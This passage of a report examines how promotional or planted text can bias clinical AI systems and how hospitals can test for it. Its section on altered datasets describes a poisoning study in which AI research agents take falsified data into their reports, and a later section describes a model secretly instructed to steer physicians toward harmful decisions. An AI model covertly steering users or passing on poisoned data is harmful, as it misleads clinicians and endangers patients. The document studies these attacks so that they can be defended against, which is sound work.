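However, a hospital that approves journals in this way also admits later articles that nobody there has read. In September 2026, the journal *Cureus* withdrew a systematic review of small language models in health care because 25 of the 35 studies listed as included matched no published source and were labelled "[Placeholder]" in the tables (*Retraction*, Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026). Its authors accepted the finding but wanted to correct the review rather than have it retracted. The article on bixonimania, the invented eye condition, had also passed peer review. Having a licence to use a text has no bearing on whether the text is correct.

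Goh and colleagues recommend that developers favour collections with more human-moderated content. They compare training data to the ingredients of a medicine, whose origin the manufacturer has to disclose, and want extra scrutiny of any model whose training outsiders cannot audit. In their proposed workflow, the vendor documents where the data came from and the hospital's IT security staff verify it before anyone uses the model. If a model passes the early checks but fails a later one, it goes to investigators, because a late failure may point to a sophisticated attack. No trial has tested these recommendations, and a hospital could follow them only if the vendor cooperated. No one seems to have measured how much limiting sources to a permitted list reduces commercial influence on answers.

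### Duplicate removal

Developers remove duplicates mainly because repeated text wastes computing time and makes a model more likely to memorise it. Removing them also limits promotion that relies on repetition. If 250 websites print a company's press release, the training set should contain it only once.

To find near-copies, software commonly cuts each text into short overlapping sequences of words and compares the two sets:

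similarity = sequences found in both texts / sequences found in either text

A press release of 1,000 words contains 996 sequences of five words. If a site changes one word in the middle, five sequences change, so the two texts share 991 of 1,001 sequences, a similarity of 0.99. A reporter who changes one word in every twenty alters about 250 sequences, which lowers the similarity to 746/1,246, or 0.60. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would remove the site's copy and keep the reporter's version.

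In the earlier example, the company added 250 documents to the 400 that compared drug A with its rivals, which gave it 38% of the discussion. If the 250 are copies of one release, removing duplicates cuts the company's share to 1 in 401, about 0.25%. If they are different articles by 250 people, the share stays at 38%. Duplicate removal also keeps five papers from one trial, because their wording differs even though the patients are the same.

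Deduplication also removes copies of sound text, so a national guideline that 300 hospitals have reposted is reduced to one copy. Published work does not seem to show whether deduplication changes which drug a model names first.

### Quality filters

A web quality filter is trained to score each page by how closely it resembles edited prose. It removes spam and gibberish but does little to stop fluent false claims. Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted text passed the filters of one open training set about as often as ordinary pages did.

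Journal articles allow stricter checks because they contain numbers that have to fit together. The GRIM test, for example, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 patients each rate their pain with a whole number from 0 to 10, their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05 and cannot be 3.47. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) list this test in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, along with Statcheck, which recalculates reported p-values, and programs that look for reused images. They add that a fabricator who invents plausible patients and does the arithmetic correctly will pass. Patient-level data can reveal fabrication that these checks miss, but developers who collect published articles rarely have those data. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between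 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44%.

Language models do not yet work as judges of article quality. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models whether thousands of articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. In every journal, each model answered yes for more than half of the articles it judged. Google's Gemma 3 did so for at least 97%, so a developer who used it as a filter would discard almost every article. A hand check of some of the models' claims found that they were sometimes wrong and sometimes trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

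### The base-rate problem

When planted documents are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more good documents than planted ones. If one document in 100,000 is planted, a collection of 10 million contains 100 planted documents and 9,999,900 good ones. A detector that catches 95% of planted documents (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of good ones (its specificity) would catch 95 planted documents and wrongly flag 99,999 good ones. Discarding everything it flags would remove about 1,050 good documents for each planted one.

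In general, with *p* as the planted share,

good documents discarded per planted one caught = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) / (sensitivity × p)

| Share planted | Specificity | Good documents discarded per planted one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 105 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1 |

Better sensitivity hardly helps, because the number of good documents discarded for each planted one caught depends mainly on the detector's specificity and on how rare planted documents are. A detector that caught every planted document would still discard 1,000 good ones for each.

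For a web crawl, discarding 1,050 documents is a small loss, because they make up only 1% of the collection and developers already discard far more than that. But the damage depends on which documents are lost. A detector that has learned to recognise promotional writing would probably make most of its mistakes on similar text, such as company reports of trials of new drugs. It might flag 1% of all documents but 30% of the articles about a drug launched last year.

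Reviewing the 100,000 flagged documents at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work, to find 95 planted ones. A second detector with the same accuracy would reduce the pile to about 1,000 good documents and 90 planted ones, which one person could read in a few weeks. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, and detectors trained on the same examples probably won't.

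Detection therefore makes most sense where planted text could form a larger share of the data, such as in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples or the handful of documents a system retrieves for one question.

### Retraction lists

According to Mo, Arora and colleagues, the Retraction Watch Database lists more than 55,000 retractions (articles publicly withdrawn by journals), over 10,000 of them from 2023 alone, and anyone can download it. A developer can quickly check the identifiers of articles in a collection against the database, with few false alarms. The check needs repeating for as long as the system is in use, because an article that passes today may be retracted next year.

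Retraction can take years. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. Half took more than 21.3 months to be retracted, and a quarter took longer than seven years. By then, other researchers had combined the trials' data with sound data in 847 systematic reviews. When the team recalculated 3,902 of the pooled results without the retracted trials, the direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Guideline writers had used 68 of the badly distorted reviews in 157 guideline documents.

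So a hospital could remove all 1,330 retracted trials from its approved collection and still keep a guideline that rests on some of them. Mo, Arora and colleagues cite a study that found only 5% of affected reviews were corrected. Some authors do check for retractions before pooling results. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis, left two of its 30 studies out of its pooled results because they had been withdrawn in a mass retraction.

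Retraction lists are also a poor guide to commercial influence. Only 34 of the 1,330 trials (2.6%) had industry funding, perhaps because company trials are better monitored or because outsiders find it harder to expose faults in them. Journals also seldom retract a paper for a weak comparator or an optimistic abstract. Retraction lists probably miss most paper-mill products too. Mo, Arora and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 400,000 papers from the past two decades closely resemble known paper-mill products. Even if all 55,000 listed retractions were for such papers, the list would cover only about one in seven of them.

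### Whether models still use retracted papers

A model might have learned about a retraction from news coverage. Thelwall tested this with 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online, because the models were most likely to know about those retractions. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given the title and abstract, OpenAI's GPT OSS wrongly labelled 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. All three models were wrong about the same 125 articles.

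They often explained that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they searched the text in front of them rather than recalling anything. Three articles in the comparison set happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and eight of the nine answers about them were correct. Adding retraction status to a document before the model reads it therefore looks much more promising than relying on what the model knows, though this evidence comes from only three articles.

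The models wrongly identified sound papers as retracted in only 28 of about 48,800 answers based on titles and abstracts. But retracted papers are also rare, at about 11 in 10,000, and the detection rate across the three models was 15%. Among 10,000 ordinary papers, a model with these rates would identify fewer than two of the 11 retracted ones and wrongly flag about six sound ones. Results in practice would probably be worse, because most retracted papers are much less famous than those in the test.

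These models worked offline. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the mid-2025 versions of nine free tools on the ten most cited retracted articles and five recent ones. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

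| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 articles) | Retracted article in topic overview, no warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three, which are sold for scientific research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on databases that their makers rarely update. Under the study's strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The team examined OpenEvidence separately because it covers only medicine. It did well on the overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles, so restricting a tool to published literature does not guarantee that it will identify which papers have been retracted.

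For *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 93 questions from the conclusions of retracted stem cell papers. They asked the models which study had reached each conclusion, so the retracted paper was the right answer. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on a retracted paper and Grok 3 based 69. The two models failed by not mentioning the retraction in 27 and 37 answers, respectively. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

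### Linking papers to registered trials

A public register gives each trial a number, which many papers print. Software can use the number to group papers from the same trial, which helps with the double counting described earlier. It can also compare published outcomes with registered ones and list registered trials that have no published results. This last use makes trial linkage unusual among the defences because it can show gaps left by selective publication, whereas a filter can only remove text that is there.

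The comparison works when people do it. The COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found an average of 5.4 undisclosed new outcomes per trial. Mo, Arora and colleagues say nobody has automated this at scale and call it a major unexploited opportunity.

The best evidence that such checks change a conclusion comes from a Cochrane review of ivermectin. Before using a trial, the reviewers checked it against six criteria, including retraction, advance registration, ethics approval and whether the results were plausible. In the first update they excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which substantially changed the results, and the review found no clear effect on deaths. Because the reviewers applied the six checks together, the effect of registration alone is unknown. Cochrane now backs INSPECT-SR, a longer list of 21 checks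 that reviewers apply by hand.

A developer could exclude any unregistered trial. Only 249 (18.7%) of the retracted trials in the Xu and colleagues study were registered, so this rule would have kept out four in five before any journal retracted them. It would also exclude many sound trials, including most of those from before 2005, when registration became common. The rule would still admit a registered company trial that compared the company's drug with too low a dose of drug B, and there would be nothing in that trial for a journal to correct.

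### Funding and payment records

The last records to attach are the authors' statements of who funded the study and which companies have paid them. Journals ask for these statements, but some are missing or incomplete. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* examined 335 retracted papers about AI. Of these, 193 (57.6%) gave no details of funding, and 68 (20.3%) had no statement about conflicts of interest. Retracted papers are likely to omit this information more often than average.

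In the United States, drug and device makers have had to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals since 2013, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. A developer could look up a paper's American authors there and add any payments the companies reported to those the authors disclosed. The developer would have to match authors largely by name, which causes errors when names are common. The database also leaves out doctors who practise outside the United States, scientists who are not clinicians, and fees to writing agencies.

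A developer who relied on payment records would have seen nothing wrong with the authors named on Wyeth's ghostwritten Prempro articles, because Wyeth paid DesignWrite for the articles and apparently did not pay the authors.

Software such as InfluenceMapper can extract the disclosures, but nobody seems to have tested how a clinical model responds to a funding or payment record. Like the "sponsored" label on software tools, such a record might reduce the influence of promotional wording without eliminating it.

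### Altered datasets and AI research agents

The most thorough test of checking a source at the moment of use is the July 2026 study in which Gyevnár and colleagues let AI research agents find altered datasets. The study covered hiring discrimination, fertility and immigration in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, self-driving car safety, and the effect of AI on people's motivation, but no medical topics.

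For each topic, the researchers took a real public dataset and made two false versions, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. They put one version at a time on a popular hosting site, with a misleading description. The hosting area was private, but the agents could not distinguish it from a public one. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the research questions, so the questions could not favour the attack. None of the questions mentioned a dataset.

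The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent ran five times on every combination of five topics, two false versions and three wordings of the question, for 450 runs in total. The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the attack fully succeeded, meaning that the false result reached the agent's report undetected and without a caveat. In another 9.78%, it partially succeeded, meaning that the agent used the false data but expressed some doubt.

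The agents flagged a problem in 27 of 450 runs (6%). They attributed the problem to poor methods or a reporting mistake in 23 of those runs and identified deliberate manipulation in only four. False versions that contradicted the original finding worked about as well as those that exaggerated it. The attack fully succeeded in 62.0% of Gemini's runs, 55.3% of Claude's and 31.3% of Codex's.

With the simplest wording of the question, 61.33% of runs ended in a poisoned conclusion, compared with 26.67% for the most critical wording. Detection rose only from 3.33% to 6.0%. The critical wording therefore seems to have helped mainly by changing what the agents looked for, so that they avoided the false dataset more often, rather than by making them much better at recognising it. In some runs that retrieved both versions, the agent doubted the genuine dataset and trusted the false one, whose description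 criticised the original. One agent stated that the false data came from a preregistered study, although nobody had claimed this.

The researchers then ran a second set of 450, with 150 runs for each of three conditions. The baseline used the simplest question. The second condition added a scientist persona, an instruction to be honest, rigorous and critical. The third added a provenance audit with five checks:

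- whether credible papers cite the dataset
- whether usage figures such as downloads look normal
- whether its statistics contain obvious anomalies
- whether it agrees with related datasets
- whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose

| Share of runs | Baseline | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Attack succeeded, fully or partly | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
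| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

Full success fell to 16.67% with the persona and to zero with the audit, though with zero in 150 runs the true rate could still be about 2%. The persona mostly made agents more hesitant in their conclusions, while the audit stopped many of them from using the data at all. When a warning from any one of the three agents counted, detection with the audit rose by another 18.67 percentage points, to 96%, though false alarms would presumably rise as well.

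Agreement with related datasets was the check most closely tied to an agent's final verdict, followed by statistical anomalies. Because the agents produced both the scores and the verdict, this shows which checks they relied on, not how well each check would work alone.

The audit also advised against a genuine dataset in three runs, or 2.0%. With that error rate and 77.33% detection, the earlier formula gives two very different results depending on how common planted datasets are. If one in 100,000 is planted, the audit would reject about 2,600 genuine datasets for each planted one it caught. If one in 100 is planted, it would reject fewer than three. The audit therefore suits the few sources an agent is about to use, but would be a poor way to clean a whole repository.

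The researchers used the same altered datasets in both sets of runs, so the attacker could not adapt to the audit. The result therefore shows that the audit defeats an attacker who doesn't know about it. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a more advanced attacker might require stronger defences, which they put outside the scope of their study. Mo, Arora and colleagues expect screening tools in general to become less effective as fabricators learn to pass each check.

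A drug company would have advantages that the simulated attacker lacked, because real journal articles would cite its data and its usage figures could be high without cheating. The strongest check compares a dataset with related data from other sources, which may not exist for a new drug. The researchers think poisoning might be harder in medicine because models have stronger priors about it, but they also expect false data in specialised fields to be harder to spot.

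The closest medical equivalent, *VERIRAG* (Klymko and Kushwaha, 2025), had less impressive results. It checked retrieved studies against 11 points on data integrity and statistics, and required more support for more extraordinary claims. Its F1 score ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 on four collections, one made up of retracted papers, and was 10 to 14 points above the next-best method. If recall and precision were equal, even the best score would mean that about a third of the positive verdicts were wrong and that the system missed about a third of the cases it should have caught.

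### What provenance leaves open

Provenance shows who published a text and perhaps who paid for it. An accurate record for John Eden's 2003 article on progestins and breast cancer would give his name, a respected journal and the month of publication. A digital signature could prove that nobody had changed the text since. The record would omit DesignWrite's part in the article because nobody had declared it, and even a complete record would not establish whether progestins cause breast cancer.

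Gyevnár and colleagues want trusted third parties to certify that datasets are real. That would help against invented patients if someone independent had seen the patients' records, but it wouldn't help with a real trial that had a badly chosen comparator.

Removing every company-funded paper would take away most of the evidence on a new drug and leave weaker text behind. Suppose a collection has 12 company reports on a new drug, 30 reviews that discuss them and 200 web pages. A filter that looks for funding statements would remove the 12 reports but keep the web pages and the reviews, whose authors may have had no funding to declare. The model would still have plenty of text about the drug, but not the trial data behind it, and the filter would favor pages that hide their funding.

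A developer can instead add documents that put the company's papers in context. The FDA's reviews describe the trials in those papers as well as failed trials that never reached a journal, but the agency publishes these reviews mainly for drugs it has approved.

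## Testing a finished system for commercial influence

A hospital that buys a clinical AI system usually cannot see which documents its developer kept or discarded, but it can ask the system thousands of questions and count the answers. Doctors using the system might well miss a problem. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians on cases in their own field, neurocritical care, with help from an AI model. In one of two conditions, the model had secret instructions to steer them towards choices that experts considered harmful. Under those instructions, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of the 190 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. Doctors would find it even harder to notice a system that favours drug A when drugs B,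 C and D are just as suitable.

### The paired test and its sample size

In a paired test, the effect of a source is a subtraction:

effect = share of answers recommending the drug with the source − share without it

In the advertising experiments by Omar's team, the difference was 12.6 percentage points (47.6% − 35.0%). The patient's details, the options and the model version have to be the same on both sides of the comparison. The tester should also shuffle the options, because a drug's place in the list can affect how often a model picks it.

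A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester needs enough answers to tell an effect from chance. If the rates without and with the source are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For the advertising result, n = 7.84 × 0.4769 / 0.0159, or about 236.

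| Rate without the source | Rate with the source | Independent answers needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 47.6% | about 236 |
| 35% | 40% | about 1,470 |
| 35% | 37.5% | about 5,790 |
| 35% | 37% | about 9,030 |

Real campaigns may well produce effects near the bottom of the table. For example, the advertisement's effect shrinks to about 2.5 points if the advertisement is on a page that the system retrieves for only 20% of questions. A tester who can see what the system retrieves can limit the test to questions that bring up the page. Finding 236 of them would take about 1,180 questions, far fewer than the 5,790 needed otherwise.

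The smaller test detects an effect but does not measure its size precisely. With 236 answers on each side and a measured difference of 12.6 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 4,600 answers on each side.

Adding any text to a question can change the answer, so the tester also needs a neutral document of similar length for comparison. It is also useful to test the same promotional text with drug B's name in place of drug A's. If the preference moves to drug B, the model is responding to the wording and not to other information about drug A. The altered text would contain false claims about drug B, so it should stay in a private copy of the system.

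### Why repeated answers are not independent

Researchers often ask a model the same question many times. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) collected 20 answers per case under each of three conditions, or 1,220 answers per condition for its 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The repeats show how much a model's answers to the same case vary, but they do not increase the number of cases tested.

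The French blog post *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026) reports that two models in Omar's experiments never chose the drug dapagliflozin for heart failure until they read its advertisement, and then always chose it. Repeating that scenario another thousand times would probably have produced identical answers, and would not have shown whether advertising affects the models' choices for high blood pressure.

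Suppose a tester uses *k* scenarios and collects *m* answers to each, with and without the source. The standard error of the average effect is then

√[(τ² + s²/m) / k]

where τ is how much the effect varies from one scenario to another (its standard deviation) and s² is the random variation in single answers, added over the two sides. More repeats shrink only s²/m, while more scenarios shrink everything. The table assumes that τ is 0.20 and s² is 0.30, both invented, and uses the same significance level and power as before.

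| Scenarios | Answers to each, per side | Total answers per side | Smallest effect the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 33 | 28 points |
| 33 | 20 | 660 | 11 points |
| 33 | 200 | 6,600 | 10 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 9 points |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 2 points |

Under these assumptions, 300 answers to 300 different scenarios are slightly better than 6,600 answers to 33. Someone who treated the 6,600 answers as independent would think the test could detect an effect as small as about 2.3 points, when the smallest effect it could detect is about 10.

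Varying the patient's age or income does not make the simulated cases fully independent. In Ueda's study, the models' first choice of product barely changed with the patient profile. For a question about products in general, the effective sample size was therefore closer to the 123 disease-ingredient pairs than to the 177,120 simulated cases.

Repeats count in full if the hospital cares only about the scenarios it tested. A clinic that asks the same ten questions every day could reasonably test only those ten, as long as it doesn't apply the result to other questions.

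A hospital that tests many drugs also has to expect false alarms. If it tests 50 at the 5% level and no source has any effect, chance alone will make about two or three appear to be affected.

### How to ask and what to count

The wording of a question can affect a model's answers more than the commercial influence being tested. *Curbside Chatbots* compared answers when a clinician, a caregiver or the patient described the same case. When asked an open question about what to do, models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. Part of the gap may come from the diagnosis, which the clinician's version always named and the others often did not. A hospital that offers a chatbot to patients should still test it with questions written the way patients write them.

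The use of brand names also varied with the audience. Among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 17% of those to clinicians and 35% of those to patients. The cause could be marketing or that lay people know the brand name better, and the audit could not separate the two.

Cases that should need no product are useful controls. In one of the audit's scenarios, which described ordinary stress, the models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 6.5% of answers to an open question and 84% of answers to a question about apps. A tester who asks only "Which app would you recommend?" would conclude that the system promotes Headspace heavily, although most people with ordinary stress who ask for general advice would not hear about it.

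Testers also have to decide what counts as a recommendation, including how to treat advice that comes with conditions. The audit used a language model to extract each treatment named in the answers and classify the advice about it. The model agreed with human coders on whether an answer advised against a treatment about as well as the coders agreed with each other (0.83 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower, at 0.67 and 0.61, when the categories also separated recommending a treatment from merely mentioning it. Of 541 answers that mentioned one of three sedatives for anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it was not a first choice. Counting every mention as a recommendation would have greatly overstated the models' support for sedatives.

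Small programming errors can distort a test's result without anyone noticing. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations and found three silent implementation failures that the original paper's description had not ruled out. It released its raw answers, labels and scripts so that others could check the work. Auditors should do the same when their findings could reduce a company's sales.

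### Removing sponsored sources

In a system that retrieves documents, a tester can remove every company-funded source and ask the questions again. The retriever then replaces those sources with the next documents on its list, so the change in the answers combines the effects of losing the company-funded sources and adding their replacements. To help separate the two effects, the tester can run a control that instead removes the same number of other documents at random, ideally ones that ranked about as high.

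Suppose the system names drug A first in 40% of answers with the full collection, 31% without the company-funded papers, and 37% when an equal number of other papers is removed instead. Removing the other papers lowers drug A's share by three points, so about six of the nine points lost by removing the company-funded papers are specific to those papers.

Those six points show that the answers depend on the company's papers, but not that the papers are misleading. If drug A is new and its maker ran all the trials, removing the company's papers might take the drug out of the answers even if every trial was sound. To find out whether the papers are misleading, the tester would need to read them or compare them with the regulator's review.

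Removing sources one at a time can show which of them affect the system's answer, but it can miss the effect of repetition. If three papers from one trial all favour drug A, removing any one may change nothing because the other two remain. The tester should also remove all three together.

A result of zero does not rule out commercial influence, because the model may have learned to favour drug A in pretraining, which this test does not detect. The tester could measure that preference by asking the questions without retrieved documents, if the product allows it.

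### Guidelines, prices and prescribing data

A tester who cannot remove anything can instead compare the system's recommendations with an outside standard. Ueda's team did this with prescribing data and prices. *Curbside Chatbots* cites a 2026 study in *NEJM AI* in which care recommended by language models cost about three times as much as the care that treating physicians chose.

Suppose drug A costs $30 a month and the other three drugs cost $6 each. If each comes first in 25% of answers, the average first recommendation costs 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 6 = $12 a month. If drug A's share rises to 40%, the average rises to $15.60, or 30% more. A hospital could calculate this without knowing why the share rose, although confidential discounts may make the prices it pays differ from published ones.

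None of these standards is neutral. A guideline often lists several suitable drugs without ranking them, so a system that always names drug A first can agree with it completely. Prescribing data reflect decades of visits by sales representatives, and a system that matched the data would reproduce the effect of those visits. Price is the easiest standard to defend when the products share an active ingredient and the hardest when they are different drugs.

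Comparing one AI system with another is an even weaker test. Wanjek (2026) warns in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that agreement among several AI systems doesn't necessarily make their advice impartial. The models in Ueda's study came from four companies but shared a preference for well-known brands.

These comparisons are most useful for deciding where to run a paired test. A drug is a good candidate if the system recommends it far more often than doctors prescribe it, despite a higher price and no support from guidelines.

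### Which sources the system cites, and who paid for them

A hospital can log every source a system cites and record who funded each one. Marketing firms already count citations from outside the systems, and EMARKETER reports which drug makers have the largest share of citations in each field, with Merck leading in cancer. For clinical purposes, who funded each paper matters more than which company the answer names.

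The hospital should compare the citations in the log with the relevant papers in the system's collection. If 70% of the blood pressure papers the system cites have company funding, but only 50% of those in its collection do, the system favours company-funded papers. The reason might be innocent, since company trials are often larger and more recent. The hospital should count trials as well as papers, because five cited papers may report on the same 400 patients.

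A system can be influenced by documents that it retrieves but does not cite, and an outsider normally cannot see them. In Omar's experiments, according to the French blog post, the share of answers that mentioned the advertisement ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the models' stated confidence did not change when an advertisement was present. Neither a list of citations with no promotional sources nor a confident tone is therefore good evidence that promotion had no effect.

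Testers can log even less when a system answers without retrieval. In *Curbside Chatbots*, 30% of answers about medication mentioned the FDA, nearly always in connection with approval or clearance. But FDA approval cannot explain why a model names drug A first if all four blood-pressure drugs are approved.

### Invented terms

Bixonimania showed what can happen when false text about an invented disease reaches the open web. A tester can do something similar without publishing anything. The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn* describes a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine* in which Mount Sinai researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots routinely explained the invented term as if it were real. Adding a one-line reminder to the prompt that some of the information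 might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half. The researchers hope developers will use made-up terms as a standard test.

A system could pass this test by treating every unfamiliar term as suspect, so the tester should also include real rare diseases and check that the system still recognises them.

A hospital that controls its own document collection could add a page promoting an invented drug to a test copy and ask relevant questions. No other document mentions the drug, so the system should never name it without the page, and any mention is evidence that the page influenced the answer. If the name does not appear in 300 independent answers, the true rate is probably below 1%. This would be an inexpensive way to test whether content in the collection can affect answers. Like bixonimania, though, an invented drug has no competing documents, so the test would overstate the risk from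 a page about drug A.

### Tracing an answer to training text

A preference that survives the removal of every retrieved document probably comes from training. Researchers can look for its source only if they can search the training data. Jia and colleagues searched theirs with a tool called WIMBD and scaled up from a sample of up to 500 documents that GPT-4o had read:

estimated relevant documents = (relevant in sample / sample size) × documents containing both terms

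If 4,000 documents mention both drug A and high blood pressure, and 60 of a sample of 500 favour drug A over its rivals, then an estimated 12% of the 4,000, or 480 documents, favour it. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 370 and 590, and mistakes by the model classifying the sample would add to the uncertainty. Finding out who paid for the documents would be a separate and much slower job, because many web pages do not name a sponsor.

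Even a complete search of the training data can only identify documents that could have caused the model's preference. Proving that they did would require training a second model without them.

The method also needs public training data, and developers of most commercial models do not release theirs. Jia and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and newer Llama models for comparison but could not search those models' training data. Public access can also end, as it did when the index for one of the study's three training sets became unavailable during the research.

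### Testing again after each update

A test result applies to one version of a system. Omar's team tested models in February 2026 and published in November, after several developers had released newer ones. Of the 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots*, only five had a dated version that the researchers could hold fixed. The developers could change some of the others without notice.

Tracking the version number would not be enough. *Curbside Chatbots* cites a 2026 paper by Roy Perlis in *JAMA Network Open*, which showed that a model's recommendations for treating depression can shift without any change to its parameters or prompt. If a system searches the web, its answers can also change overnight when someone publishes a new page.

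A practical test is to ask the system a fixed set of questions on a schedule and after each announced update. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 answers a month and the system names drug A first in 25% of them. A difference of about four percentage points between two months would be larger than chance usually produces. But twelve such comparisons a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent. Collecting a fresh set of answers after each alarm would rule out most of the false ones.

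A confirmed change could have a legitimate cause, such as a new trial or a revised guideline, so the hospital would need to check what else happened that month. It should also keep some questions secret, since a vendor who knows the whole set could adjust the system to pass. It should save the raw answers because it can't collect the baseline again once the developer retires the old model.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

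The tests so far look for patterns across many answers, whereas a knowledge-graph check like the one Alber's team built examines one statement at a time. It helps catch outright falsehoods, and an outsider can run it on saved answers.

A graph built from published papers can contain ordinary bias as well as planted links like those from Scorpius. Journals, for instance, exaggerated the effect of antidepressants. A graph that recorded only "drug treats depression" would not reveal the exaggeration, and a check against one that recorded the journals' effect sizes would accept the exaggerated figures.

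Building the graph from regulators' approved labels would keep out planted papers. However, the graph would also flag sound advice about uses that doctors accept but regulators have not approved, and someone would have to update it when labels change.

Checking answers against even a perfect knowledge graph would not detect a preference among the four acceptable drugs, because the graph would correctly link all of them to high blood pressure. The check also cannot flag an answer for leaving out a cheaper drug, because it only examines what the answer states.

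Other checks on single answers have the same limit. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) proposes a way to identify harmful recommendations and promotion of unapproved uses, which might catch a claim like Wyeth's that hormones prevent dementia. Stanford and Harvard researchers tested 31 models on 100 real primary care cases, and the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. A hospital should want to know that, but a model with no severe errors could still favour one company's products.

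### What an outsider can test alone

| Test | Can a hospital or researcher run it without the developer? |
|---|---|
| Paired test with text added to the question | Yes, if the system accepts pasted text |
| Paired test or source removal in the document collection | Only if they control the collection; otherwise the vendor must provide a way to exclude documents |
| Comparison with guidelines, prices and prescribing | Yes |
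| Log of cited sources and their funders | Yes for sources the system shows; no for those it retrieved but did not cite |
| Invented terms in questions | Yes |
| Tracing to training text | Only if the training data are public; otherwise the developer must search them |
| Repeat tests after updates | Yes on a schedule; the developer must announce updates for tests timed to them |
| Knowledge-graph check | Yes, on saved answers |

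A regulator or a large hospital may be able to demand the cooperation that a university researcher can only request. Without that cooperation, an outsider can still show that a system's recommendations are skewed but often cannot show which text skewed them.

The main published tests did not examine the products that hospitals buy. *Curbside Chatbots* sent single questions directly to the models, without the added instructions, memory and web search that a consumer product may use. Omar's team also tested models rather than a deployed clinical service, and the published evaluations of OpenEvidence assessed accuracy. No independent audit of a deployed clinical system for commercial influence is widely known, though a vendor or hospital may have run one privately.

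The work required helps explain why outsiders have not done more testing. Under the assumptions in the table of scenarios, detecting a two-point effect takes 20,000 answers on each side, or 40,000 in total. That is about 0.1% of the questions OpenEvidence reportedly received in September 2026, but a researcher typing the questions into a website by hand, at one a minute, would need about four months of full-time work.

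## What the law asks of advertisers and developers

A hospital may be able to show that its AI system favours a particular drug without knowing whether anyone broke a rule. In the United States and the European Union, drug advertising law applies to the company that sells the drug, and device law applies to the company that makes the software. Neither clearly covers text that passes from the drug company to the software company through a web crawl or a search index.

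### US rules on drug promotion

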